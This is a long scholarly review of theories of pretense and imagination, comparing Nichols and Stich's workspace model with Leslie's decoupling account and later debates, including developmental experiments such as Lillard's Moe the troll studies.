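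The brackets around "banana" show that the premise only points at the object, as the word "this" does, and leaves out its properties. Nichols and Stich concluded this after asking some students, while they were pretending that a banana was a telephone, whether they were also pretending that you could sometimes eat or peel a telephone. The students said no. If the premise had been *this banana is a telephone*, in the way that *this animal is a mammal* is a belief, their pretend telephone should have been edible. Leslie and Frith had made a similar change to Leslie's notation ten years earlier, when they moved the banana outside the quotation marks. An object's properties can still influence whether a player picks it. The psychologist Paul Harris told Nichols and Stich that children are more likely to use a banana than an orange as a telephone.

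Scripts, which are packets of knowledge about how familiar situations unfold, also enter the workspace. All the students in the fast-food scene ordered, then paid and got their food, then ate. When one cashier opened with "Welcome to Wendy's", the customer's knowledge of the menu ruled out tacos but left many other options, and she chose the small hamburger with ketchup that she always ordered. A student who had played a rude diner explained that playing is more fun when you are not yourself. Neither the premise nor the script settles such choices, so Nichols and Stich added a Script Elaborator, which fills in whatever cannot be inferred. The term names a job that something in the mind must do, and they admitted that they had no detailed account of how it is done.

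### A real desire

The parts of the theory described so far would let someone imagine a tea party while sitting still. Nichols and Stich accept this, and offer the workspace as a theory of imagination too. To explain why people act out what they imagine, they add an ordinary desire. The pretender really wants to behave like some person or thing in the world described in the workspace. She also has a belief, drawn from the workspace, about what that behavior would be, and her practical reasoning combines the two as it would any other belief and desire. Stich would have the same kind of reasons if he saw Nichols shuffling about saying "Chugga chugga, choo choo" and did something similar because he wanted to.

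The pretender wants to act *similarly*, and her other desires limit how similar her actions will be. One student who heard the imaginary noise in the basement pretended to call the police on the real telephone. She touched 9, 1 and 1 without pressing the buttons, because she did not want the police to come. The desire to act only similarly also explains the unfinished actions that Leslie's 1987 model did not cover, such as lifting a cup and stopping short of the lips. If Nichols and Stich are right, a pretender should go further when her actions have fewer unwanted consequences, and the same student should happily have pressed the buttons on a toy phone.

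This part of the theory does not fit every case of pretense. A child who pushes a pencil along a table saying "vroom" is pretending that it is a car, but nobody behaves that way toward a real car. Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, therefore revised the theory so that the pretender wants to bring about events that resemble, in noticeable ways, the events described in the workspace. Pushing the pencil while saying "vroom" resembles a moving car making noise. They were answering a broader criticism by Friedman and Leslie (2007), who objected that accounts of this kind make the young child "a behaviorist about pretense".

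### The upturned cup

The Nichols and Stich model can also explain how a child at Leslie's tea party knows which cup is empty. The premise *we are going to have a tea party* enters the workspace first. After the child pretends to pour, the workspace also contains *the green cup is full* and *the other cup is full*. Her beliefs about cups, liquids and parties enter too, but the UpDater keeps out her belief that both cups are empty. When she sees the experimenter turn the green cup upside down, that goes into the workspace as well. Combined with her knowledge that liquid falls out of upturned containers, it leads to *the green cup is empty*, and the UpDater removes *the green cup is full*. She now believes that the green cup would be empty if the party were real, and she points to it when the experimenter asks for the empty cup.

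Leslie's decoupler reaches the same answer differently. It retrieves the rule about upturned containers when needed and applies it inside the quotation marks, whereas the workspace starts with nearly everything the child believes and drops whatever conflicts with the pretense. To avoid contradictions, Leslie and Frith forbid inferences that mix the emptiness of the real cup with the fullness of the pretend one, while Nichols and Stich leave the real emptiness out of the workspace. In Leslie's theory, the child also represents at every step that she is pretending, but a child with a workspace need only represent cups and tea.

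At the end of the game, the child's Belief Box and her workspace both contain *the green cup is empty*. Nichols and Stich used this case against one reading of a proposal by Josef Perner, who compared pretending with storing facts about different times. A child must not mix up "I am 2 years old" with "I am 3 years old", so her mind marks one of them as past or future. Similarly, Perner suggested, it could mark a pretend scenario as "nonreal" or "hypothetical". If he meant that pretenses and beliefs are about different things, he was mistaken, because this child believes and pretends the same thing about the green cup. The difference has to lie in what each representation does. Perner may have meant that, in which case, Nichols and Stich say, his view is a version of theirs.

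The other cup raises a difficulty that they did not discuss. It looks empty throughout the game, so the child keeps getting the belief that it *is* empty from sight, and the UpDater has to keep rejecting that belief. What we see usually overrules what we assumed earlier, but in the game the earlier assumption has to hold. If the UpDater simply favored the latest information, the pretense would end as soon as the child looked at the cup. Something must protect the premise, and likening the premise to a newly learned fact does not explain how.

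### What crosses back

The separate workspace allows a short explanation of quarantine. The child does not come to believe that some bananas are telephones, because *this [banana] is a telephone* was never in her Belief Box. Alone, this nearly restates the fact, since a representation outside the Belief Box is just one that does not act like a belief. The connections between the boxes make the explanation informative. Beliefs pass into the workspace in bulk through the filter, but only certain things come back.

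Some of the beliefs that come back from the workspace are conditional. As the description grows, the pretender forms beliefs of the form *if p were the case, then q would (or might) be the case*, where *p* is the premise and *q* is something in the workspace. The child really believes that if this were a telephone, she could talk to Daddy on it. That belief is true, so it can safely join her other beliefs, and together with her desire to pretend, it guides what she does. A weakness of the model is that it requires two-year-olds to have beliefs about what would happen if something false were true. Nichols and Stich infer these beliefs from the behavior they are meant to explain, without separate evidence that such young children have them.

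The pretender may also form beliefs about her pretending. When the researchers interrupted a student during the cake scene and asked what she was doing, she said she was pretending to stir the egg, the flour and the milk. On this model, she has a representation in the workspace about eggs and flour, which drives the game, and another in her Belief Box about herself. Nichols and Stich think people form beliefs about their own pretending in much the same way that they come to know their own beliefs and desires, and they deliberately avoid the dispute about how that happens. They also hold that a young child might have only the workspace representation.

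The model may also explain why Gopnik and Slaughter found that children could recall past pretenses about a year before they could report their own past false beliefs. A child remembers a game by holding a true belief, such as *I pretended the cup was full*, and nothing that happens later gives her a reason to drop it. When she learns that a belief was false, the UpDater replaces it, so she has to work out what she used to believe before she can report it. Leslie's theory predicts the easy recall equally well, because it holds that the child represents throughout the game that she is pretending. The result is evidence only against theories that treat a pretense as a brief belief.

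### If the premise simply joined one's beliefs

Nichols and Stich found a theory of roughly that kind in the work of the philosophers Robert Gordon and John Barker. It grew out of an account of how people predict one another that Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s. Suppose Stich wants to know what Nichols would do if Nichols heard a burglar in his basement. Stich could consult a general theory of how people behave, or his mind could add an imaginary belief, *there is a burglar in the basement*, to his own beliefs and let his decision-making system work out what to do. The system decides to dial 911. Before Stich reaches for the phone, a mechanism intercepts this decision and turns it into a belief that Nichols would dial 911. Supporters call this off-line simulation, because the decision-making system runs without its usual connection to action.

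The idea applies to more than decisions. Nichols, Stich and colleagues pointed out in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (1996) that a mind could take almost any of its components off line and use it for a second purpose. Harris, for example, had proposed that we predict which sentences other English speakers will find grammatical by how those sentences sound to us.

Gordon and Barker applied the idea to pretense in 1994. Children who play at making mud pies accept the premise that certain lumps of mud are pies, add it to their existing beliefs, and reason from there. Nichols and Stich call this *on-line* simulation because the pretender carries out the decision. They inferred the model from Gordon and Barker's brief discussion and said they could not be certain it was what the two had in mind.

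If the theory puts pretend premises in the Belief Box, they argued, it cannot explain quarantine. The pretender would believe the premise and everything she inferred from it, and nothing in the theory removes those beliefs when the game ends. Stich would go on thinking that an intruder might appear at the top of the stairs. The theory also leads to contradictions. While Stich pretends there is a burglar, he believes that the basement is empty, since otherwise he would stop pretending and do something about it. Both representations would be in his Belief Box, and nothing would keep his reasoning from breaking down.

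Their other objections concern action. A real belief in a burglar explains why Stich calls the police, because he already wants not to be hurt. But a child who has just had a large meal can still pretend to eat mud pies, even though she doesn't want pie. People can also easily pretend to be trains or dead cats, which have no desires. The theory also predicts the wrong behavior when the desire is present. A hungry child who believed the mud was pie would eat it, but real children make eating motions without eating it. Gordon and Barker had noticed that pretenders do not really call the police, but they did not reconcile this with their claim that pretend decisions lead to action.

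Nichols and Stich then tried to repair the theory, and each repair made it more like their own. Marking the premise in the Belief Box so that it doesn't act like a belief outside the game amounts to giving it a separate box. Preventing contradictions requires an UpDater to filter the beliefs that join the premise. The theory must also explain motivation, which some simulation theorists would do with imaginary desires. But if an imaginary desire for pie had the same force as a real one, the child would eat the mud pie, and a child pretending to be a dead cat has no suitable imaginary desire to act on. A real desire to act out what the workspace describes explains both cases.

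The objections about quarantine and contradiction apply only to a literal reading that other simulation theorists did not share. Harris had proposed that the mind prefaces a pretend episode with a marker meaning "In this episode, imagine that". Currie held that imagining is a different attitude from believing, with its own role. The argument about mud pies is also not decisive, because it assumes that imaginary desires move the body as strongly as real ones. Anyone who accepts that imaginary beliefs have weaker effects than real beliefs can say the same of imaginary desires. The dead cat is a better counterexample, because a dead cat has no desires for the pretender to imagine. It shows that people can pretend without imaginary desires, though not that such desires never play a part in pretense.

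### What the model leaves open

The model depends heavily on the UpDater, but Nichols and Stich say they have no idea how it works. When new information comes in, the UpDater must quickly find which of a person's thousands of beliefs are affected, without checking them all. Cognitive scientists call this the frame problem, and it had troubled them for decades. Nichols and Stich replied that the difficulty is not specific to pretense. People who hear that a president is dead usually revise their beliefs quickly and fairly well, so some mechanism must be doing this, and pretense requires nothing harder of it.

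The reply works only if pretending and learning call for the same revisions, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Someone who learned that the empty-looking cup was full of tea would begin to mistrust his eyes or suspect a trick with glass, but a child who pretends that the cup is full does neither. So the UpDater would need to treat a premise differently from a piece of news, which requires some way of distinguishing them. Nichols and Stich allowed that there might be differences between the two jobs, but the one they discussed concerns motives. In an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, heavy users of caffeine were much less likely than light users to believe evidence that it was harmful. Wanting something to be false might interfere much more with what we come to believe than with what we pretend.

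Nichols and Stich also left open why people want to pretend, though they suspected that the answer lies in evolution, as it does for why people want sex. The philosopher Peter Carruthers had proposed that children pretend because they enjoy manipulating their own mental states. Nichols and Stich objected that this would require very young children to be aware of those states, and that it would not explain why children act out their scenarios instead of just imagining them.

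A more serious problem concerns autism. Nichols and Stich agreed with Leslie that autistic children's difficulties with pretense and with false beliefs probably have a common source, which they identified as the system that puts representations into the workspace. They also suggested that reasoning about hypothetical situations depends on the same workspace. Together these claims imply that autistic children should reason badly from false premises, and in 2000 Nichols and Stich called for research on whether the two deficits occur together. Their 1996 chapter with Leslie and David Klein had already described a relevant experiment by Scott, Baron-Cohen and Leslie, in which children heard "All pigs can fly. Porky is a pig" and had to say whether Porky could fly. Typical four-year-olds and children with Down's syndrome did rather poorly because their knowledge of real pigs kept interfering,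 while the autistic children did very well. When the experimenters asked the children to form a picture of the situation in their heads, the other groups improved and the autistic children did much worse, apparently because talk of mental pictures confused them.

This result is evidence against a general fault in loading the workspace, but it is not conclusive. A child might get from "all pigs" to "Porky" by following the words, without imagining a world in which pigs fly. If the autistic children succeeded this way, they could still have this fault. Otherwise, either pretense and hypothetical reasoning do not share a workspace, or autistic children's difficulty with pretense has another cause.

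### Are quotation marks a box?

Stich and Tarzia write that putting a representation in quotation marks is "simply a notational variant" of assigning it to its own box. They say that Leslie's theory and the workspace theory differ only in terminology on how to quarantine pretense. Stich is a party to this dispute, since he helped devise the Possible World Box and the 2015 paper defends a revised version of his theory against Leslie's.

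The argument for equivalence is still good, and Nichols and Stich had already made it in 2000. Boxes and quotation marks are both only ways to mark that some representations behave differently from others. Both theories use the same concepts inside the game as outside it, let ordinary knowledge into the game, and use ordinary inference to develop it. Nichols and Stich credited Leslie for the overlap, describing this part of their theory as a variant of part of his.

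Leslie rejected the equivalence in the 1996 chapter he wrote with them. Their account has no "pretend box". To pretend is to place in the *Belief Box* a representation that, roughly, someone is pretending such and such. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has the belief *I pretend of this banana that "it is a telephone"*. The child pretends the quoted part but holds the whole belief to be true. In 2002 Leslie stated the difference in general terms. Having a belief depends on how the mind processes a representation, whereas pretending, in humans, depends on which representation the mind has and involves no special mode of processing, such as a pretend box.

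Nichols and Stich acknowledged Leslie's position in a footnote, and replied that he needs to reject the box only because he separately claims that pretenders use the concept PRETEND. Without that claim, they said, the marks and the box are equivalent. But it is doubtful that Leslie's marks can distinguish pretense from belief without PRETEND. The marks also appear after BELIEVE, so a mark shows only that the enclosed content is not being asserted, and the rest of the structure shows who has what attitude toward it. Without that structure, a marked expression has no stated role, and the role that Nichols and Stich give it is that of their workspace. They have therefore shown that Leslie's theory can be cut down to match part of theirs, which is weaker than showing that the two theories completely agree.

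Stich and Tarzia are also too harsh when they say that Leslie's theory doesn't address how the pretend world gets built or how it avoids contradictions. Leslie's account of the upturned cup does address the first question, and Leslie and Frith's separate levels address the second. However, Leslie gives no principle for deciding which of a child's beliefs belong in the game. Nichols and Stich assign that decision to the UpDater, but they cannot say how it decides.

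## 1993 to the 2010s: does imagination reason with belief's machinery?

Nichols and Stich's account of how a pretend game develops relies on imaginings and beliefs sharing one mental "code". In 2000 they described this only as a possibility they found attractive. Nichols's *Imagining and believing* (2004) focuses on the single code and applies it to puzzles about fiction, such as why people have feelings about characters they know do not exist.

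### Format, inference and effects

Nichols and Stich define a shared code as one in which pretense representations get their meaning in the same way as beliefs, so any mechanism that works on both will treat them alike. The inference mechanism, for example, treats *Hamlet is the Prince of Denmark* as having the same logical form as *Charles is the Prince of Wales*. Nichols and Stich don't require the code to resemble a language.

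The hypothesis leaves open which mechanisms take input from imagination, and discussions of it often conflate three claims. The format claim is that imaginings and beliefs are represented in the same format. The inference claim is that the same processes reason with both. The effects claim is that both have the same effects on emotion and action. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, imaginings and beliefs could share a format even if the emotional system responded only to beliefs, and the same processes could reason with both formats if the mind first translated one into the other.

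The claim about effects needs limits because, as Stich and Nichols (1997) pointed out in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, an imaginary belief with all the causes and effects of a real belief would *be* a real belief. They agreed with the philosopher Jane Heal that theorists must show separately, for each kind of mental state, that an imaginary version can do the work of the real one. They also warned that some apparent evidence for this is misleading. An Ames room is built to distort apparent size, so a dog in it may look larger than a man. You can predict how the room will look to a friend by looking into it yourself, because your visual systems are alike. But you are looking at a real room, so your prediction gives no reason to think that an imagined room could drive your vision.

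Heal argued that people use the same abilities on suppositions as on beliefs. Someone who believes *q* and *r* can infer *p*, and someone who only supposes *q* and *r* can see that *p* would follow. Gregory Currie, who later wrote *Recreative Minds* (2002) with Ian Ravenscroft, proposed that imagination evolved for trying out courses of action. He reasoned that a trial run should produce roughly the same feelings as the real situation, but that it would be dangerous if it also produced the behavior. He concluded that imagination keeps belief's links to bodily feeling but loses its links to action, so the effects claim is true of emotion but not of action.

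### Reasoning about water that isn't there

Leslie's tea party had shown that two-year-olds can work out which of two empty cups is empty in the pretense. Harris and Kavanaugh extended this work in 1993. According to Sobel's *Understanding pretense as causal inference* (2023), they found that when someone pretends to spill water on a table, young two-year-olds understand that the table is now "wet". The table was dry, so the children had to apply what they knew about real water to imaginary water.

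Infants may do something similar. In a 2007 experiment by Onishi and colleagues, 15-month-olds watched an actor pretend to pour water into one of two cups. They looked longer when the actor then pretended to drink from the other cup, which suggests they had not expected this. In 2011 Tee and Dissanayake found that infants of this age also distinguished expected from unexpected actions when the actions were real. They concluded that the infants were noticing incoherent sequences of actions and might understand nothing about pretense. The inference claim predicts one set of expectations for real and pretend pouring. But an infant who has merely learned that people drink from the cup they have just filled would react the same way, without reasoning about imaginary water.

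An experiment by Bosco and colleagues (2006) makes that explanation less likely for toddlers. With a little help, toddlers could follow someone who pretended to pour water into one of two shoes and then pretended to drink from the "full" one. They are unlikely to have learned a routine for drinking from shoes.

These experiments show that children use their ordinary knowledge when they reason about a pretense. They do not show that children reason about pretense and reality with the same process, because a separate process with access to the same knowledge would reach the same answers. Better evidence would be children making the same mistakes about both, especially mistakes that do not come from missing knowledge.

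The evidence on mistakes is mixed. Shtulman and Carey (2007) found that children between four and eight could easily tell possible events from impossible ones, but the younger children tended to call improbable events impossible. A four-year-old may deny that anyone could drink onion juice. Sobel suggests that a child this young knows too little about vegetables to imagine how someone could make it, so gaps in her knowledge limit both what she can believe and what she can imagine. Yet when he and Deena Weisberg asked four-year-olds in 2012 to sort events for a story, the children grouped improbable events with ordinary ones and kept impossible ones apart. Sobel argues that children take the story setting to mean they need not rely on their own experience. Both results could come from one reasoning process that starts from different assumptions, or from two separate processes.

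Counterfactual reasoning raises another difficulty for Nichols and Stich, who thought that one workspace probably serves pretense and other reasoning about unreal situations. If so, we might expect these abilities to appear together. But children pretend by the age of two, and some studies find that preschoolers can reason about what *will* happen under some condition before they can reason about what *would have* happened. Beck and colleagues (2006) proposed that young children think through an imagined event without relating it to what actually happened, and that the harder step is grasping that several outcomes are possible. This explanation is compatible with a shared workspace, because a child at a pretend tea party only has to follow the game. Buchsbaum and colleagues (2012) found that children who were better at working out the results of a pretense about what certain objects cause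 also tended to be better at answering counterfactual questions about the same objects. A shared process would explain this correlation, but the correlation doesn't establish that there is one.

Sinhababu, in *Imagination and Belief*, objects that beliefs combine less readily with imaginings than with other beliefs. If I imagine that I am Spider-Man and believe that Spider-Man does not exist, I do not conclude, or even imagine, that I don't exist. If I imagine trying to shoot webs, my belief that I would fail does not make me imagine failing. He concludes that we add believed details to an imagined scene only when the rules for imagining it allow us to.

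In both of Sinhababu's examples, though, the belief conflicts with the premise. Nichols and Stich's UpDater filter would keep such beliefs out of the workspace, so on their theory no strange conclusion should follow. To test the inference claim, we need beliefs that are compatible with the premise, and these seem to combine with it quickly. The child at the tea party, for example, combines her real belief about upturned cups with the imaginary tea.

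Imagination must also keep many worlds apart, whereas a person's beliefs are about one actual world. Children and adults recognize that Batman and Superman share a world and that Narnia is a different one. Preschoolers also keep their own games separate, so a block that was a pillow in one game does not have to be a pillow in the next. The mind would therefore need either several Possible World Boxes or a single one with labels for different worlds, much like Cosmides and Tooby's source tags. Either arrangement adds to belief's machinery, but inference within each world could still work in the ordinary way.

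### Additions and biases

Pretenders also invent details that don't follow from the premise, like the student waiter's Japanese sword, and Nichols and Stich attribute such details to their Script Elaborator. These inventions are therefore evidence that imagination involves more than the inferences we use for beliefs. They don't show that pretenders use a different kind of inference to work out what does follow from the premise.

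Ordinary causal knowledge also shapes what people add to a story. In a 2013 study by Weisberg and colleagues, four-year-olds heard a story of either all ordinary or all impossible events, then chose an event to continue it. They chose realistic events for both kinds of story. They could recognize impossibility, because when the researchers called four impossible events "daxy", the children picked another impossible event as a further example. They also didn't simply prefer realistic pictures, since they chose at chance when asked which picture they liked best. Weisberg and Goodstein (2009) found that adults, too, apply real-world knowledge to fiction. They expected certain real-world laws to hold in every fictional world they considered, and mathematics to hold whatever the world was like.

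Another objection starts from Nichols and Stich's own suggestion that a person's wishes may affect her beliefs more than her pretenses. They did not think this threatened their theory, since one mechanism can work to different standards in different settings. But they had no data on pretense. Researchers could collect some by adapting Kunda's caffeine experiment, asking heavy and light caffeine users to *pretend* that caffeine is harmful and comparing what they infer. If the groups still differed, the bias would lie in something that belief and imagination share.

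### Is the format a picture?

Some evidence suggests that imagination has more in common with perception than with belief. In an experiment by C. W. Perky (1910), people looked at a blank screen and tried to imagine objects on it, while Perky projected faint images of those objects and slowly made them brighter. People imagining a banana did not notice that they were looking at a picture of one, and said that their imagined banana had changed size or position. Philosophers dispute what this proves, but O'Craven and Kanwisher (2000) also found that imagining faces and places activates brain regions very similar to those active in seeing them. Sinhababu adds that beliefs lack this sensory character. If I falsely believe that my phone is on the bedside table, I do not see a phone there.

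The format claim would be hard to defend if all imagining worked like this, but the word "imagination" covers several things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes between building a representation, taking a certain attitude toward one, and having one in a perception-like format. The format claim concerns the attitude of imagining *that* something is so, which may not need a picture. Susanna Schellenberg points out that one can imagine world peace without any image of it, and her *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion* (2013) therefore treats imagery as only one form of imagining.

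The main argument for a common format is still indirect. People combine what they know about liquids with the tea they imagine, and a single format explains this without a translation step. Nobody in this debate has observed the format, and a fast enough translator would produce the same behavior.

### Fear of what is not there

Nichols and Stich suspected that emotional systems, like the inference mechanism, work on both boxes. Psychologists regularly produce emotions in the laboratory by asking people to imagine things. In 1992, Buss and colleagues found that men's heart rates rose significantly when they imagined their partners having sex with someone else. The emotional effects can also outlast the pretense. Harris and colleagues (1991) had young children pretend that an empty box contained either a monster or a rabbit. When left alone with the box, those who had pretended it held a monster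 were less likely to approach it, though they knew it was empty.

Some reactions to fiction may not involve imagination. Schellenberg describes a moviegoer who recoils when a tiger leaps toward her from the screen. If she recoils because she briefly takes the tiger to be real, or because of low-level visual processing, her reaction is not evidence about imagination. The relevant case is a moviegoer who is frightened of the tiger while fully aware that it is only in a film.

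In other cases, imagining something and believing it clearly cause different emotions, as Nichols himself discussed in 2006. People laugh at the end of the world in *Dr. Strangelove*, and philosophers calmly consider thought experiments about disasters that would horrify them if they happened. As Sinhababu explains, Nichols replied that what we feel also depends on our desires and on what we attend to. A viewer who wants to enjoy a black comedy does not dwell on the billions of deaths, but if she did, she would feel horror. Nichols could therefore accept the difference in emotions and still hold that imagination and belief share a single code.

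This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a difference in attention or desire could explain almost any difference in feeling. A fair test would hold both constant and compare the emotions. Nichols and Stich also said in 2000 that they did not know whether imagining something always has the same *kind* of emotional effect as believing it. *Imaginative Acceptance and Attending Emotionally to Fiction* offers another possible explanation of why fiction moves us. It compares imagining with "acceptance" in practical reasoning, and suggests that the same cognitive and emotional mechanisms serve both. If that is right, emotions about fiction are evidence of shared machinery, but that machinery's main job is not necessarily to handle beliefs.

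### Premises that people will not imagine

Abe, the boy who refused to pretend that a monster was coming, could presumably have imagined it but did not want to be scared. Another kind of refusal has puzzled philosophers more. Readers will accept a novel in which ships travel faster than light, but if the narrator remarks that a man was right to murder his neighbor for being dull, many will think the murder was wrong even in the story. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. It seems hard for the workspace theory to explain, since a premise is supposed to displace the beliefs that conflict with it, and it isn't obvious why moral beliefs should be an exception.

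Several philosophers addressed the problem in *The Architecture of the Imagination*, a 2006 volume edited by Nichols. Tamar Gendler argued that readers resist mainly because they think the author is also inviting them to believe a corresponding moral claim about the real world. If so, resistance protects the reader's beliefs and doesn't reveal a separate way of reasoning. Kendall Walton, according to a review of the volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, held that the hardest puzzle is why we do not let authors settle certain matters in their own stories. That puzzle concerns what makes something true in a fiction, and its answer may have little to do with how imagination works.

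Weinberg and Meskin (2006), in *Puzzling over the Imagination*, argue that everyday psychological concepts cannot solve the puzzle but a theory of cognitive architecture can. One architectural explanation might be that the mechanism that judges right and wrong takes input from both imagination and belief. Given the description of the murder, it would judge that the man did wrong, which contradicts the narrator. Resistance would then result from imagination and belief sharing this mechanism.

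But premises usually survive this kind of conflict. A child keeps pretending that a cup is full even though she can see that it is empty. A full explanation has to show why a moral judgment can override a premise when eyesight cannot, and why someone who balks at imagining that a murder in a novel was right can still suppose that it was for the sake of argument. Weinberg and Meskin treat the difference between imagining and supposing as a third puzzle for their approach. If the two have the same content but engage different mechanisms, sharing a format with belief does not determine how much of belief's machinery will respond.

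### Imaginary desires

Beliefs and desires together produce action, so some philosophers think that imagination needs its own version of desire too. Currie argued that if we understand other people by simulating them, we must simulate what they want as well as what they believe. He and Ravenscroft called these states "desire-like imaginings", and Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan called them "i-desires". They could help explain how someone can want Desdemona to live but be annoyed if a director changed the ending.

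Nichols and Stich did without such states. They used the mud pies and the dead cat to argue that a real desire to behave somewhat like the thing in the workspace is enough. Doggett and Egan replied that pretenders often do not try to copy the real thing. A child pretending to be a cat says "meow", which is quite unlike the noise somebody would make if he believed he was a cat. Children playing roosters cry "cockadoodledoo" in English and "kikerikii" in German, although the roosters themselves presumably sound much the same.

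Schellenberg accepts this evidence but sees no need for a new kind of state. On her view, the child has an ordinary kind of desire, whose content is to make something true *in the fiction*, and the conventions of the game determine which noises do that. This explains the rooster case better than a desire to behave similarly does. Doggett and Egan object that a desire about fictions requires too much sophistication. The philosopher David Velleman raised a related worry, that absorbed children do not seem to be thinking about the fact that they are making believe. But a desire can guide behavior without occupying one's thoughts, so his observation is not decisive. Gendler once posited "make-desires" but later gave them up.

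Imaginings also need help from real beliefs to produce action. In Schellenberg's example, a child pretending to be a crocodile stretches out her arms to serve as its jaws. To do this, she must still believe that they are her arms and that arms would make good jaws. Doggett and Egan's model, in which imaginings and i-desires produce action in place of beliefs and desires, leaves out these beliefs.

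### A continuum between imagining and believing

Schellenberg disagrees with Nichols and Stich, who put imagination and belief in separate boxes. Her evidence is immersion, in which people lose themselves in a game or a part and stop thinking about the fact that they are imagining. She argues that a person immersed in being a talented wizard may start to take it as true that she is one. The person's state has then lost some of imagination's typical roles and gained some of belief's. Schellenberg puts imaginings and beliefs in a single box, on a range with pure cases at either end, like the shades between yellow and red. She thinks a good actor can move quickly along this range.

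Shen-yi Liao and Doggett answered with the example of a mother who reluctantly plays a police officer in her daughter's game and gradually becomes gripped by it. If her immersed state were partly a belief that she is an officer, she should be ready, to some extent, to act on it outside the game, perhaps by calling the police department about her missing paycheck. It's much more natural to say that she imagines being an officer more and more vividly. Sinhababu also offers an explanation for why the change feels seamless. Seeing food on a plate leads smoothly to the belief that one can eat it, but nobody concludes that some states are halfway between seeing and believing. In the same way, vivid imagining could lead smoothly to beliefs about what is happening *in the game*.

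Schellenberg concedes that a child immersed in pretending to be a crocodile still has the standing belief that her arms are arms, though she is not thinking about it. This weakens Schellenberg's case, because immersion could then be a change in attention that leaves the child's beliefs as they were. Readers sometimes pick up false claims from fiction and later take them as true, but an imagining can become an ordinary belief in this way without passing through a state between the two.

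Egan defended intermediate states on different grounds, citing delusions such as Capgras, in which people claim that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One man asked his wife Wilma where Wilma was, and when she said she was right there, he told her Wilma had probably gone out. Such claims resist evidence and affect the rest of a person's thinking less than a belief normally would, yet some patients attack the supposed impostor. Egan therefore placed delusions between belief and imagination. Sinhababu prefers an explanation based on emotion. Patients with Capgras recognize a face but do not feel the usual familiarity, and this strange experience leads them to an ordinary but false belief. Even if Egan is right about delusions, they would be poor evidence about games, since people who pretend readily give up the premise when the game ends.

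### How far the sharing goes

The inference claim has the best support. From the age of two, children apply ordinary causal knowledge to imaginary events, and the main objections concern either beliefs that the UpDater would filter out or what pretenders invent. The experiments cannot rule out a second reasoning mechanism that works the same way, but they give no reason to propose one. The format claim is plausible mainly because it explains how imagined and believed premises can combine so easily, and it has no independent support. The effects claim fails for action and holds only partly for emotion. Imagining can make the heart race and keep a child away from an empty box, but how strongly people feel, and sometimes what they feel, depends on what they want from the story and which parts they dwell on.

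## 1993 to 2026: must a pretender understand pretending?

A child can work out on her own what happens to imaginary tea, but she often pretends with somebody else, and then she must also make sense of what the other person is doing. When her mother pretends to talk to Daddy on a banana and hands it over, the child has to see that her mother is neither confused nor showing her a real use for bananas. Leslie and his critics agree that the child must quarantine the pretended telephone from her beliefs, whether with quotation marks or in a separate workspace, but they disagree about what she must understand about her mother.

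Leslie (1994) argued that the mother's behavior makes little sense as a physical event involving a woman and a banana, so the child has to see her mother as an agent who takes the attitude of pretending toward the description "it is a telephone". To do this she uses the concept PRETEND, which Leslie held to be innate. Nichols and Stich replied in their 2003 book *Mindreading* that the child needs only to see that her mother is "behaving in a way that would be appropriate if p were the case", where *p* is the premise that the banana is a telephone. A child could recognize that without any idea that people have minds.

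### Recognizing what one can already do

The main argument for PRETEND is still Leslie's point that children begin to pretend and to recognize pretense at about the same age. Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, add that studies of children's play at home report no earlier stage of purely solitary pretending. They would expect such a stage if pretending were only a process like remembering, since an infant can remember without being able to tell that someone else is remembering.

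Jarrold, Carruthers and colleagues, in *Pretend Play*, answer that two abilities can appear together without depending on the same process. A child who plays alone has no obvious need to represent that she is pretending. They also dispute that copying a representation, as Leslie's decoupler does, produces a representation *of* a representation. The decoupled copy is still about the banana, just as a painting made from a photograph is a picture of the sitter, not of the photograph.

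A defender of Leslie might say that even a small child knows she is pretending, because she does not eat the mud pies. Jarrold and colleagues reply that she needs only to keep pretending distinct from her other attitudes and act accordingly. She also knows that mud pies taste bad, and nobody concludes from this that she is thinking about her own desires. This is a good reason to doubt that solitary pretense requires the concept of pretending. Joint pretense is harder to explain without that concept, because the child must interpret another person.

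### Moe the troll

If two-year-olds understood pretending as something people do with their minds, older children should be able to say so. In 1993 Lillard tested this with a troll named Moe, who had never seen a kangaroo and did not know that kangaroos hop, but was hopping like one. The experimenter checked that the child had accepted both facts, then asked whether Moe was pretending to be a kangaroo. The correct answer is no, because nobody can pretend to be an animal they know nothing about. Each child answered four questions of this kind.

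Most young children said that Moe was pretending to be a kangaroo, even though he knew nothing about kangaroos. In Lillard's 2001 review of experiments from her own and other laboratories, four-year-olds averaged 26% correct over 23 experiments, and five-year-olds averaged 46% over 11. A given child tended to get all four questions right or all four wrong, and gave similar answers three weeks later, so these averages do not come from guessing. About a quarter of four-year-olds seemed to understand that a pretender needs the relevant knowledge, and the rest seemed to think that acting like a kangaroo was enough. The same children did as well as others of their age on false-belief tests. This is a problem for the view that children first learn about mental representation by pretending, since many of them understood that beliefs can be false before they understood that pretending depends on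 what the pretender knows.

Lillard also asked children more directly whether pretending involves the mind. In *Lion Kings or puppies*, Lillard and Sobel (1999) asked 24 children, whose average age was four years and eight months, to sort cards into three boxes. One box was for things you can do with only your mind, one for only your body, and one for things that need both. All 24 had correctly sorted nearly all the control cards, such as "Think about your teacher" and "Get wet in the rain". The children chose one of the two boxes that included the mind 43% of the time for ordinary pretenses, such as pretending to be a puppy, and 58% of the time for pretending to be fantasy characters, such as Batman. Ten of the children did better with the fantasy characters and none did worse.

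Children's answers therefore depend on what the pretense is about. Lillard and Sobel suggest several reasons, including that a character who exists only in the imagination makes the mind's role more obvious. Children also do better when they judge their own actions. In a study by Robert Mitchell, an experimenter asked four-year-olds to reach for some keys, remarked that they had looked like a cat, and asked if they had been pretending to be one. They correctly said no on 63% of trials. When another person reached for the keys in the same way, the children were right on only 32%. A child knows that she was only trying to get the keys, but apparently gives little weight to what another person intended.

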